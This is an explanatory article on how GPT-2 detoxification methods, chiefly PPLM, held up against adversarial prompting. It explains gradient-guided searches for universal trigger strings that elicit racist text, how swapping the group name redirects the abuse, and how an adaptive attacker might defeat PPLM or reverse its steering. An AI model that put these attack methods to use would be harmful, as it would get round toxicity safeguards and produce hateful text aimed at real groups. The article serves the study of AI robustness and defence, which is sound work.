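# How well detoxification methods for language models held up under adversarial prompting

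## Toxic output, how it is measured, and the kinds of adversarial prompt

A language model is a program that estimates which word is likely to come next in a text, and it can write text by repeating that estimate. Such models learn from very large collections of web pages, and some of what they write is insulting, hateful or otherwise abusive. Researchers call this output toxic. Between 2019 and 2021, several groups developed ways to reduce it, called detoxification methods, and tested them mostly on GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 is tiny by the standards of 2026, and results on it are now of historical interest. The methods lowered toxicity on ordinary prompts, but they may not do so when someone chooses or constructs a prompt to defeat them. The same problem now concerns chat models that developers train to refuse harmful requests.

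### How a model continues a prompt

GPT-2 handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000. Given a prompt, the model computes one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities. If token v has logit zᵥ, then

P(v | prompt) = exp(zᵥ) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The program draws one token at random from this distribution, adds it to the end of the prompt, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it.

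Sampling from a language model's full distribution works badly. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) attributed this to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens, which are individually improbable but together come up often enough to derail the text. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Nucleus sampling, which the same paper proposed, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the list of candidates is short where one word is obvious and long where many would fit. For example, if the vocabulary had only four tokens, with logits 3, 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. Top-k sampling with k = 2 would keep the first two and rescale their probabilities to 0.73 and 0.27. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 would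 keep three, because the first two add up to only 0.88.

Neither rule depends on toxicity. Both remove an abusive word if it is in the tail and keep it if it is among the likely candidates. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to text in its training data, including abuse. For *RealToxicityPrompts*, which also supplied the field's standard test prompts, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) ran an automatic classifier over WebText, the 40 GB of web pages on which OpenAI trained GPT-2. The classifier marked 4.3% of the roughly 8 million documents as toxic, or more than 300,000, although OpenAI had already used a blocklist to keep out links from offensive Reddit forums.

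Even a 4.3% share of toxic training text can matter, because the model conditions on the prompt. After the opening of a hostile forum post, the most likely continuation is more hostile text. Gehman and colleagues saw the influence of both training data and prompts in CTRL, a model with a control token that selects a style of text. With no prompt, CTRL's Wikipedia style produced noticeably less toxic text than its web style. When both styles continued sentences taken from the web, most of that gap disappeared.

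Detoxification methods step in at different points of this process. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, compared the four main families:

- Fine-tuning on non-toxic text continues the training of the base model (the pretrained model before any detoxification) on documents with low toxicity scores.
- Plug-and-play attribute models leave the weights alone and use gradients from a toxicity classifier to shift the model's internal representations while it writes.
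- Discriminator-guided decoding uses a second language model to estimate, for every candidate token, whether choosing it would make the text toxic, and reweights the candidates accordingly.
- Ensembles of experts and anti-experts add to the base model's logits the difference between the logits of a model tuned on non-toxic text and those of a model tuned on toxic text.

Methods that act during generation have a steering strength, which sets how strongly they steer the model away from toxic text. Lowering a token's logit by 2 divides its odds against any other token by about 7.4. This is a large reduction, but the model can still produce the token, and a prompt that raises the same logit by 2 cancels the reduction unless the method steers more strongly in response.

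### Scoring toxicity and fluency

Nobody can read millions of continuations, so nearly all these studies relied on Perspective API, a free scoring service that Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, has run since 2017. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxic comments as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable ones that would probably drive people out of the conversation. The service also scores narrower attributes such as threats, insults, profanity and attacks on identity, but the detoxification studies mostly kept to the main toxicity score. It runs from 0 to 1, and by convention a text counts as toxic at 0.5 or more. (Gehman and colleagues wrote "at least 0.5" in their paper and "above 0.5" in their code, as Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, noticed; it makes little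 difference.)

Researchers disagree about what a Perspective API score means. Gehman and colleagues took it as the probability that a text is toxic, and their own judgements matched the classifier's on 80 of 100 samples of GPT-2's output. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, a review of 241 papers that use or study the service, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a collection in which half the texts were toxic, a far different mix from any real corpus. They say a score of 0.9 reflects more confidence than a score of 0.6, not a more severe insult. The classifier also scores each text without information about the speaker, the target or the conversation.

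The Perspective API has also changed over time. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same RealToxicityPrompts prompts in February 2023, the number rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Scores from different years are therefore not comparable. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service, after which nobody will be able to reproduce the scores.

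Because sampling is random, one continuation per prompt would be a poor guide to a model's behaviour. The usual procedure draws k continuations for each of N prompts. Write s(yᵢⱼ) for the toxicity score of the j-th continuation of prompt i. Then

expected maximum toxicity = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ s(yᵢⱼ)

toxicity probability = (1/N) × (number of prompts i for which maxⱼ s(yᵢⱼ) ≥ 0.5)

The first formula averages the worst score for each prompt. The second gives the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. Gehman and colleagues set k to 25 and used nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 and continuations of up to 20 tokens. Liu and colleagues kept these settings.

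Both figures describe the worst of 25 continuations, not typical output. If a fraction q of a prompt's continuations is toxic, the chance of at least one among 25 is 1 − (1 − q)²⁵, which is 22% for q = 1%. Undefended GPT-2 had a toxicity probability of 0.48 on non-toxic prompts, which a q of only 2.6% would produce if all prompts were equally risky. With 10 continuations instead of 25, a q of 1% gives about 10%. Gehman and colleagues drew only 10 per prompt for the slowest method they tested, which by itself tends to lower that method's scores.

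A model that produced only full stops would score perfectly on toxicity, so the studies also measure fluency, usually by perplexity. For a text of n tokens to which a scoring model assigns the probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ ln pᵢ )

which is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities. For two texts of four tokens each:

- probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25: perplexity 4
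- probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.01: perplexity about 8.9

A single surprising word can more than double a text's perplexity. Liu and colleagues used GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, to score the output of the smaller model they were steering. A rise in perplexity after detoxification counts as a loss of fluency, but very low perplexity can also indicate poor text. Holtzman and colleagues measured a perplexity of 12.4 for human text. Generating text by always picking the most probable token gave 1.5, and about three quarters of those texts ended in a repeating loop. Sampling from the full distribution gave 22.7, and nucleus sampling at p = 0.95 gave 13.1, close to the human value. Perplexity depends on the scoring model and the kind of text, so values from different studies are not directly comparable.

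### Five grades of prompt

All of these numbers depend on the prompts. The studies used five kinds, which run roughly from the weakest test to the strongest.

1. Neutral prompts are ordinary sentence openings that score below 0.5 themselves. They show how often a user who means no harm would meet toxic text. Liu and colleagues based their main comparison on 10,000 of them.
2. Openly toxic prompts score 0.5 or more. They take no skill to write, and they raised undefended GPT-2's toxicity probability from 0.48 to 0.88 in the tests of Gehman and colleagues.
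3. Hard natural prompts also come from real text, but researchers select them because models have already continued them toxically. Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts for which each of five undefended models produced at least one continuation scoring 0.9. For 327 prompts the detoxified versions of GPT-2 did so as well. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves, but others were innocuous and merely opened a quotation or began a stock phrase.
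4. Triggers are short token strings that an optimisation procedure constructs. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for strings that push a model towards a chosen kind of output whatever text follows them. Their search needs white-box access, meaning that the attacker can compute the model's gradients. Trying such a string on a detoxified model after optimising it on the base model is a static attack. In the terms of *AuxBlocks* (2019), a paper on defending neural networks, the static attacker knows the model and does not know the defence.
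5. In an adaptive attack the attacker optimises the string against the defended system itself. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of defences for image classifiers, requires that the attack come after the defence is complete and make use of knowledge of how it works.

A method can pass at one grade of prompt and fail at the next, for a different reason at each step. Toxic tokens start with low probabilities after a bland opening, so a modest reduction is enough to keep them out, but they start with high probabilities after an abusive opening, and the same reduction may leave them the most likely. A method that handles abusive openings may be responding to the swear words in the prompt, and some hard natural prompts contain none. Those prompts are still English sentences, similar to the training text of the method's classifier or expert models. A trigger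 can be a string that no person would write, and there is little reason to expect a classifier to be accurate on it.

Average toxicity also differs from maximum toxicity. A low toxicity probability on 10,000 web sentences is good evidence about other web sentences. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10²⁸ six-token strings, and an attacker needs only one that works. No sample of natural text, however large, comes close to showing whether such a string exists.

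Evaluations skip the step from static to adaptive attacks more often than any other. Let J(t, M) be the rate at which string t gets toxic output from model M, and let t* be the string that maximises this rate for the base model. Detoxification replaces M with a different system, M′. A low J(t*, M′) is unsurprising, because the search that found t* did not use M′. The relevant quantity is the maximum of J(t, M′) over all t, which a new search may find at a different string.

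Before the detoxification studies began, research on image classifiers had already shown that defences which passed their original tests could fail against stronger attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) circumvented seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference that year. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen more, all of which their designers had tested with adaptive attacks. A failed adaptive attack is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because the attacker may not have tried hard enough. Defences for language models have failed in the same way. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past twelve of them, most at success rates above 90%, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero.

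Jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get past a model's refusals, do not always produce more unsafe responses than plain requests. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight openly available chat models with harmful requests, first stated plainly and then placed inside known jailbreaks. The overall share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. However, three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe responses to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests, possibly because they recognised the jailbreak and refused for that reason alone, or because they failed to understand the request inside it.

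## Trigger strings that made GPT-2 produce racist text in 2019

In 2019 Wallace and colleagues searched for a short prefix that would make GPT-2 write racist text. They found a six-token string of gibberish, made up of word fragments followed by the name of a racial group. They prompted the model with this string alone and judged 63 of 100 continuations to be explicitly racist.

The 2019 attack targeted the smallest GPT-2, called the 117M model after its number of parameters (the weights that training adjusts), although OpenAI later gave the figure as 124 million. OpenAI had released the weights in February 2019, so anyone could download them and compute gradients. Researchers have since used the same kind of gradient-based search against chat models trained to refuse harmful requests.

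### The objective

Write t for the trigger and Y for a set of target texts, in this case hateful statements. The search looks for the t that minimises

L(t) = average over y in Y of Σᵢ ln(1 − P(yᵢ | t, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁))

where yᵢ is the i-th token of the target y. Each term falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the next token of the target, so a low L means that the model is likely to write the targets after the trigger. Wallace and colleagues used about thirty statements. Heidenreich and Williams (2021), in *The Earth Is Flat and the Sun Is Not a Star*, who repeated the search on other topics, give the number as 32. The point was not to have GPT-2 recite these statements. A prefix that makes thirty of them likely should make many similar ones likely too.

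The full objective also puts a user's text between the trigger and the target, and averages over many such texts, because the trigger should work whatever the user writes. Wallace and colleagues found that leaving out the user's text gave similar results, so an attacker needs only the thirty statements.

The logarithm of 1 − P is an unusual choice, and it most rewards making already likely tokens nearly certain. Raising a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers its term by 2.3, while raising it from 0.001 to 0.01 lowers it by only 0.009. In *Towards Controllable Biases in Language Generation*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2020) adapted the search to maximise the ordinary log-probability of the targets, which gives more weight to raising low probabilities. With that objective, the first increase gains 0.1 and the second gains 2.3.

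### How the search chooses tokens

Trying every six-token string is impossible, and even improving a string one token at a time is slow. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so testing every replacement at each of the six positions would take about 300,000 runs of the model per sweep through the string.

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, had found a shortcut while attacking text classifiers. A model represents each token as a vector of numbers, called its embedding. The gradient of L with respect to the embedding e of a trigger token describes how L responds to small changes in those numbers. If a candidate token has embedding e′, then the effect of the swap is roughly

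L(after the swap) − L(before) ≈ (e′ − e) · ∇ₑL

If embeddings had only two numbers, and the current token was at (1, 1) with a gradient of (2, −1), a candidate at (0, 2) would have an estimated effect of (−1)(2) + (1)(−1) = −3. A candidate at (2, 1) would have an estimated effect of +2, so the search would prefer the first candidate, whose value is lower. Computing the gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the model, and scoring the whole vocabulary then takes little extra computation.

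The estimate is exact only for very small changes, and replacing a token is a larger change, so Wallace and colleagues used it only to shortlist candidates. They started with "a" repeated six times and worked from left to right. At each position, they ran the model with each of the 100 tokens that had the best estimates and kept the string with the lowest actual loss. One sweep needs about 600 runs instead of 300,000.

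A beam search refines the procedure by keeping several candidate strings at each step, since the best first token may depend on later ones. It greatly improved the attacks that Wallace and colleagues made on reading-comprehension systems, but for GPT-2 they kept only one string. They had few graphics processors and suspected that a larger search would have found better triggers, so their success rate is a low estimate of what the method could do. The version of the method that Sheng and colleagues used took only one to two hours on one consumer graphics card.

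When Wallace and colleagues restarted the search from random strings, the runs ended at similar losses. The researchers took this as a sign that many effective triggers exist. If so, blocking one published trigger removes very little of the risk.

### What GPT-2 wrote after the trigger

For the main test, Wallace and colleagues generated 100 continuations with the small model, using top-k sampling (k = 10), and sorted them by hand. They labeled 63% as explicitly racist, 20% as about race but not racist, 25% as offensive in some other way and 2% as none of these. Each text got only one label, but the shares add up to 110%, so at least one must be wrong. Elsewhere in the paper, they repeat the 63% figure and put the racial or offensive share at 98%.

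GPT-2 sampled each token from only the ten most probable (k = 10), so the trigger had moved racist words into that group.

The group name was not enough to cause this. With that one word as the prompt, only 2% of 100 continuations contained explicit racism.

Wallace and colleagues then gave the same string to the next larger model, which they call 345M. They labelled 58% of 100 continuations as explicitly racist and found the text more fluent. With samples of 100, each model's rate has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the two models may well have been equally vulnerable. The larger model shares its vocabulary and training data with the smaller one, so this was an easy test of transfer. Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023), in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, also used the trigger to get racist text from OPT-350M, another developer's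 model, but gave no rate. Later triggers have transferred inconsistently between chat models, according to *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024).

Wallace and colleagues call their triggers universal, meaning that they work in front of any input, but the paper has less evidence for this claim. They measured the 63% and 58% rates with no user input, and for GPT-2 they support the wider claim with only a few printed examples. The rates do not cover cases where a long, friendly message follows the trigger, which might have weakened its effect.

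### The same search with other targets

To measure how often the search succeeds, Heidenreich and Williams kept the same search settings and changed the target statements. They chose four topics, wrote a supporting, an opposing and a mixed set of targets for each, and generated 50 triggers per set. They then drew 20 texts from the small GPT-2 for every trigger and counted how many were on topic. The ranges below span the results for the three sets.

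| Topic | Average of 50 triggers | Best trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine safety | 83–88% | 100% |
| Climate change | 73–86% | 100% |
| PizzaGate (a political conspiracy theory) | 17–50% | 50–95% |
| Flat Earth | 6–19% | 55–75% |

Because each of the 50 triggers was judged on only 20 texts, the best one will look somewhat more effective than it is. An attacker can still discard the triggers that fail, and for every topic at least one trigger worked half the time or more.

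The search controlled the subject of the text more easily than the opinion in it. On climate change and vaccines, GPT-2's training largely determined the opinion. Triggers on climate change tended to produce text accepting that humans cause it, even when the targets denied this, and triggers on vaccines tended to produce anti-vaccine text whatever the targets said.

Sheng and colleagues had more success controlling attitude. They looked for triggers that changed how GPT-2 wrote about particular groups, such as men and women or Black and White people. Their objective rewards the wanted combinations, for example negative text about one group and positive text about the other, and subtracts the log-probability of the unwanted ones. Their preliminary tests suggested that the subtraction strengthened the effect, which may explain why they did better than Heidenreich and Williams, who only rewarded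 their targets. They scored 1,000 texts per condition with a classifier and found that triggers could widen or reverse the gap between two groups.

Triggers could also narrow the gap between demographic groups. In DialoGPT, a conversational model built on GPT-2, one trigger raised the average score for how favourably replies portrayed people with typically Black names from 0.30 to 0.53, and people with typically White names from 0.37 to 0.52. The search for triggers increases the probability of whatever texts the user supplies, hateful or not.

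Sheng and colleagues also noticed that the generated text shared subjects with the trigger. A trigger with fragments related to cameras and nature led to text about photography and nature. *Talking Nonsense* (2024) reported the same pattern for gibberish prompts on later models, where a token such as "wiki" helped elicit text from Wikipedia. Such strings are meaningless as sentences, but their pieces carry associations from the training data.

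### Deleting, reordering and replacing the trigger's words

Subhash and colleagues split the 2019 trigger into four words, the last of which was the group name, to find out which ones mattered.

They first deleted words from the left, generating ten sentences with each shortened version. Racist output became rarer with each deletion. The group name alone produced none, which is consistent with the 2% rate that Wallace and colleagues had measured.

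Next they tried all 24 orders of the four words. Six orders produced coherent racist text. The attack worked for five of the six orders that end with the group name, but for only one of the other 18. A split that uneven would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. A likely reason is grammatical. When a prompt ends with the name of a group, the model usually continues with a statement about that group.

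Replacing the group name gave the clearest result. Wallace and colleagues had already reported that the trigger could name other racial or religious groups and GPT-2 would still produce egregious text. Subhash and colleagues confirmed this for several groups, and the abusive text targeted whichever group the trigger named. Nationalities worked too, although the target statements had not mentioned them. By contrast, when they put each of 100 random English words in the last position, only five led to problematic text, and one of them was "atheist", which also names a group.

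These results suggest that the opening fragments make hostile text likely, and the identity term at the end determines whom it targets. The term is nearly necessary but not sufficient, and which group it names hardly matters. Blocking only the original group name would therefore miss variants that name other groups, while blocking every group name would also stop harmless sentences about those groups.

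The evidence for this interpretation is limited to one trigger, ten sentences per deletion and the researchers' own reading of the output. Subhash and colleagues do not say how many texts they generated for each order or which model they used for these tests, and they warn that the findings may not generalise. Reordering the words also changes how the tokeniser splits them, so some orders may have failed for that reason. The identity term matters partly because the tests looked for racist text, which has to be about a group. With a random last word, the model may have produced text that was hostile but would not count as racist.

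Subhash and colleagues suggest that gibberish triggers work because the model represents them internally much as it represents the target texts. To test this, they averaged GPT-2's final-layer vectors over each sentence and compared the averages after reducing their 768 dimensions to between 3 and 250. The trigger for racist text was close to racist statements, including some that the search had never used, and farther from positive sentences about racial groups, so the shared group name does not explain the closeness. Triggers about vaccines and the flat Earth were also close to sentences supporting the opposite view, which is consistent with the weak control over opinion that Heidenreich and Williams found. But reducing dimensions can change distances, and closeness does not prove that the similarity causes the racist output.

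### A target with no defence

GPT-2 was trained on raw text with no human labels, according to Hugging Face's *GPT-2* page, and nothing in that training discouraged racist output. The trigger only had to make racist web text more likely than other kinds, with no refusal, classifier or lowered logit to overcome.

Openly toxic prompts also made undefended GPT-2 write toxic text, so an attacker did not need an optimised trigger. Wallace and colleagues compared their trigger with the bare group name but not with a hostile human-written sentence, so their results do not show how much the optimisation added. The trigger's advantage was that it contains no insult for a word filter to catch.

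The trigger attack on GPT-2 could not show whether detoxification would help. That requires testing a defended model against both static and adaptive attacks. "Plug and Play Language Models" reported a static test before the end of 2019.

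## Plug-and-play attribute models and their test against triggers in 2019

Later in 2019, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, a team based mostly at Uber AI, introduced PPLM in *Plug and Play Language Models*. PPLM is a general method for controlling the topic or sentiment of a model's output, and the team also used it to steer GPT-2 away from toxic text. When they tested it against triggers, PPLM reduced the share of toxic passages from 63.6% to 4.6%. But the triggers came from a search on plain GPT-2, so the attack was not designed to get around PPLM.

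### Steering with a small classifier

Let x be a text and a an attribute that the user wants it to have, such as being non-toxic. By Bayes' rule,

p(x | a) ∝ p(x) p(a | x)

The language model supplies p(x), and a separate classifier supplies p(a | x), the probability that the text has the attribute. Suppose GPT-2 had only two possible continuations, an insult with probability 0.6 and a polite reply with probability 0.4, and the classifier gave them a 0.1 and a 0.9 chance of being non-toxic. Multiplying the two probabilities for each continuation gives 0.06 and 0.36, which rescale to 0.14 and 0.86. The method is called "plug and play" because the user can replace either part without retraining the other.

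Sampling exactly from p(x | a) would require a classifier score for every possible continuation. PPLM approximates it by altering what GPT-2 has stored about the text so far. Each layer stores a key vector and a value vector for every token already in the text. The key determines how much that token contributes to the processing of the next one, and the value is what it contributes. Earlier text affects later predictions only through this cache, H, so changing H changes what the model writes next without changing its weights.

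For each new token, PPLM goes through these steps:

1. GPT-2 computes its probabilities for the next token as usual.
2. PPLM averages the embeddings of all the candidate tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and feeds the average back into GPT-2 as a stand-in for the token it has not yet chosen. The classifier scores the result.
3. A backward pass gives the gradient of that score with respect to the cache, and PPLM shifts the cache a small distance in the direction that makes the attribute more likely.
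4. PPLM repeats the second and third steps, 3 to 10 times in all.
5. GPT-2 computes new probabilities from the shifted cache, and the program draws a token from the ten most probable.

The shift ΔH starts at zero, and each repetition changes it by

ΔH ← ΔH + α g / ‖g‖^γ, where g = ∇ log p(a | H + ΔH)

The step size α sets the steering strength, and the exponent γ sets how much PPLM evens out large and small gradients. For detoxification, Dathathri and colleagues took ten steps with α = 0.02 and γ = 1. When γ is 1, every step has length α whatever the gradient's size, so each layer's cache moves by at most 0.2 per generated token.

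Dathathri and colleagues trained their single-layer toxicity classifier on comments from Jigsaw's Toxic Comment Classification Challenge, a public competition. The classifier averages GPT-2's output vectors over the whole text, including the prompt, and takes a weighted sum of the numbers in that average. It has about a thousand parameters per attribute, compared with 345 million in the version of GPT-2 that they steered. To detoxify text, PPLM moves GPT-2's cache against the gradient of the toxicity score.

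### Keeping the text fluent

A classifier's score can rise without the text improving. Dathathri and colleagues warn that steering by the classifier alone soon leads to "unrealistic adversarial or fooling examples", which score well but have very low probability under the language model.

PPLM has two safeguards against this. The first adds a penalty to the quantity that the gradient steps try to improve. The penalty is 0.01 times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the steered and the original token probabilities, a measure that is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they separate. The second mixes the two distributions just before sampling. If p is the original probability of a token and p̃ the steered one, the program samples from

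(1/β) p̃^0.9 p^0.1

where β makes the probabilities add up to 1. In log-odds this is a weighted average, nine tenths steered and one tenth original. If steering divides a token's odds by 100, the mixture still divides them by about 63. So the mixing gives up little of the steering, and it cannot rescue a text that the steered model has already spoiled.

The text degrades quickly when the step size, α, is too large. In one demonstration, Dathathri and colleagues steered sentences about the potato towards science, using a list of scientific words instead of a trained classifier. The output was readable up to α = 0.04, but it broke down into repetitions of the word "experiment" at 0.05 and consisted of little else at 0.1.

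Smaller losses of fluency are harder to detect. When Dathathri and colleagues used a classifier to steer GPT-2 towards positive or negative sentiment, the share of passages with the intended sentiment rose from 19.3% to 39.6%, but human judges' average fluency rating fell from 3.54 to 2.79 on a five-point scale. Perplexity barely changed, from 42.1 to 41.8, so it did not reflect the loss that the judges noticed. Generating ten passages, discarding repetitive ones and keeping the one the classifier scored highest brought fluency back up to 3.29 and raised the share with the intended sentiment to 73.7%. The detoxification test used neither the ranking nor the repetition filter, so it resembles the condition rated 2.79, but the team published no fluency scores for the detoxified passages.

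### The detoxification test

Dathathri and colleagues generated nine new triggers with the search code that Wallace and colleagues had released, and added the published one. They also used three ordinary prompts, each just the name of an ethnic or religious group. For each of the 13 prompts they took 50 passages from plain GPT-2 and 50 from GPT-2 with PPLM, and four volunteers labelled passages as toxic or not.

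| Prompt | Toxic, plain GPT-2 | Toxic, with PPLM | Published p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten triggers | 318 of 500 (63.6%) | 23 of 500 (4.6%) | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸⁶ |
| Name for Asian people | 5 of 50 (10%) | 3 of 50 (6%) | 0.23 |
| Name for Jewish people | 6 of 50 (12%) | 2 of 50 (4%) | 0.07 |
| Name for Black people | 4 of 50 (8%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 0.36 |

PPLM reduced toxic output for all ten triggers, so the result was not due to chance or to a single string. Plain GPT-2 wrote toxic text in 48% to 82% of samples, depending on the trigger, while GPT-2 with PPLM did so in 2% to 12%. The trigger that Wallace and colleagues had published was the most effective on plain GPT-2, producing 41 toxic passages out of 50, compared with two under PPLM.

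Because people labelled the passages, PPLM could not have scored well merely by exploiting flaws in its own classifier. But the toxicity labelling was less careful than the labelling elsewhere in the paper. For topic and sentiment, three of nine paid annotators judged each passage without knowing which method had produced it. For toxicity, Dathathri and colleagues say only that the four volunteers gave yes-or-no labels. They don't report how many people read each passage, how often the readers agreed or whether they knew which passages came from PPLM. Bias is possible, but it would have to be very large to account for a fall from 318 to 23.

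The results for the three group names are much less informative. Across all three, the number of toxic passages fell from 15 to 10 out of 150, a drop that chance would produce about one time in seven. With only 50 passages per name on each side of the comparison, even a real halving from 10% to 5% would have reached statistical significance only about a quarter of the time. For the name for Black people, the count rose from 4 to 5, which is evidence of neither harm nor benefit. The published p-value for that name, 0.36, also appears to be wrong. The other p-values match a one-sided test of whether toxicity fell, and that test gives about 0.64 for a rise from 4 to 5.

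The table shows that under PPLM the triggers were no worse than the bare group names, at 4.6% against 6.7%, a difference well within chance. PPLM seems to have removed nearly all of the extra hostility that the triggers caused, but some hostility remained that it could not remove. This may consist of prejudiced statements in polite words, which a one-layer classifier would struggle to detect, but nobody has published an analysis of the 33 passages.

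The remaining 4.6% also matters more if someone can prompt the model repeatedly. At that rate, 25 samples would include at least one toxic passage about 69% of the time.

### Disruption or detoxification

PPLM could have defeated the triggers just by disturbing GPT-2's cache, whether or not the change steered the model away from toxicity. A trigger is tuned to the exact computations of one model, so any change to the cache might break it. Dathathri and colleagues did not include a simple control that steered GPT-2 towards an unrelated attribute with steps of the same size. If that had reduced toxicity after triggers just as much, the toxicity classifier would explain little of PPLM's effect.

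There is some evidence against this explanation. The published trigger, which had the 82% rate, had already transferred from the smallest GPT-2 to the 345M model. The two models have entirely different weights, so the trigger was not very fragile.

PPLM also did not depend on swear words in the prompt. All nine new triggers contain a swear word, an openly hostile word or a dated racial term, which a classifier trained on abusive comments could have detected. The published trigger contains none of these, yet its 4% rate under PPLM was about the same as the 4.7% average for the other nine. The classifier may have responded to the hostile text as GPT-2 began to write it, or to GPT-2's internal vectors for the trigger. Later work by Subhash and colleagues found that these vectors resembled those for racist sentences.

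A second method matched PPLM's total on the same strings, with 23 toxic passages out of 500. In *Leashing the Inner Demons*, Xu, He and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a small GPT-2 on toxic text that GPT-2 had written, then used it to make the tokens it favoured less likely. The match is partly a coincidence, since they used no human raters and copied the PPLM figures from the earlier paper. Still, two quite different defences stopped most of these triggers, which suggests that the triggers were an easy test for any method that lowers toxicity at all.

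### What an adaptive attacker would have to optimise

No published study appears to have optimised a trigger against PPLM itself, so the following discussion of such an attack relies on inference from the design of the two methods.

The attacker would keep the target statements and the token-by-token search of 2019 but compute the loss from PPLM's output probabilities instead of GPT-2's. The trigger would then affect the loss both by changing GPT-2's predictions directly, as before, and by changing each of the ten gradient steps that PPLM takes in response. Computing an exact gradient for the trigger would require differentiating through those steps. Because each step is itself computed from a gradient, this involves second derivatives, repeated ten times for every token of every target.

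Randomness would not hinder a trigger search against PPLM. The attacker only needs the probabilities of target statements known in advance, so nothing has to be sampled, and PPLM computes its shift from the averaged embedding, not from a random draw. Computing time is a greater obstacle. Plain GPT-2 can score all the tokens of a known sentence in one pass, while PPLM has to process them one after another. Xu and colleagues measured 0.33 seconds per token for PPLM on GPT-2 Large, a model about twice the size of the one in the 2019 test. With thirty target statements of ten tokens each, one candidate trigger would take about 100 seconds to evaluate, and a sweep of 600 candidates about 17 hours on a single graphics card. That is slow but well within reach of a determined attacker, and running candidates in parallel would shorten it.

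The attacker could also avoid the second derivatives. The 2019 search used gradients only to shortlist candidates, so a rough gradient that ignores PPLM's inner steps might be good enough, as long as the attacker includes those steps when measuring each shortlisted candidate's loss.

Another option is to attack the classifier. Making it confident that the text is harmless would not shrink PPLM's steps, because γ = 1 fixes their length, but it could change their direction. If the classifier's gradient is close to zero, most of the remaining gradient comes from the KL penalty, which pulls the cache back towards plain GPT-2. A trigger that both encouraged hostile text and flattened the classifier's response could in principle make the KL penalty, which is meant to preserve fluency, counteract the detoxification. Whether six tokens are enough to do both is an open question.

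Image classifiers provide the closest evidence on how such attacks turn out. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) examined nine defences that, like PPLM, run an optimisation on each input, and found that all nine were less robust than reported. The one most similar to PPLM adjusts a network's internal activations by gradient steps. Its designers had reported that it classified 34.5% of attacked images correctly. Under Croce and colleagues' attacks, it classified 5.6% correctly, compared with 0% for the same network without the defence. An attacker of PPLM would also face two of the difficulties they list: gradients that vanish or explode over many inner steps, and long running times.

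Croce and colleagues also found that a static attack can be weak for reasons unrelated to the defence. One of the nine defences had withstood images prepared against the undefended network, partly because the standard attack stopped as soon as that network made a mistake. When they continued the attack until the network was confidently wrong, more of the images also fooled the defended version. The GPT-2 triggers may also have been weaker than they could have been, because they came from a small search.

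Text is harder to attack than images, because an attacker can change a pixel slightly but has to swap a whole token. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) concluded that weak text optimisers and the heavy computation required made standard adaptive attacks more difficult on language models. This difficulty reflected the tools of 2023 and gave little protection in the end, as Nasr and colleagues showed when they got past twelve defences in 2025. PPLM would be unlikely to do much better than those defences, though the size of the drop is unknown.

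The 2019 test was also narrow because all its triggers were gibberish. In *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers*, Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues (2022) looked for attacks on DialoGPT that would pass as normal conversation. They used one-word triggers to make a model write candidate messages, then sent the most toxic one. These messages had a perplexity of about 160, compared with 39 for ordinary DialoGPT conversation and around ten million for gibberish triggers. Human judges found toxic replies in roughly 20% of conversations, whether the attack was fluent or gibberish. Mehrabi and colleagues did not include PPLM among the defences they tested.

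Their own defence masks the words that provoked a toxic reply. On GPT-2 with ordinary web prompts, it cut toxic output by 81% according to the classifier it used, but by only 31% according to Perspective API and 23% according to a third classifier. Any method that relies on a classifier could similarly look more effective when that classifier also measures the results.

### Reversal, speed and later tests

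PPLM can protect against toxic text only when a service runs the model for its users and gives them no control over the decoding. Anyone who runs the model themselves can set the steering strength to zero and get plain GPT-2 back, or reverse the sign of the gradient so that the same classifier steers the model towards abuse. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that nearly the same mechanism could produce more toxic language, but they judge that the method's value outweighs this risk. The added risk for GPT-2 was probably small, since the weights were public and a trigger or a hostile opening already produced such text without a classifier.

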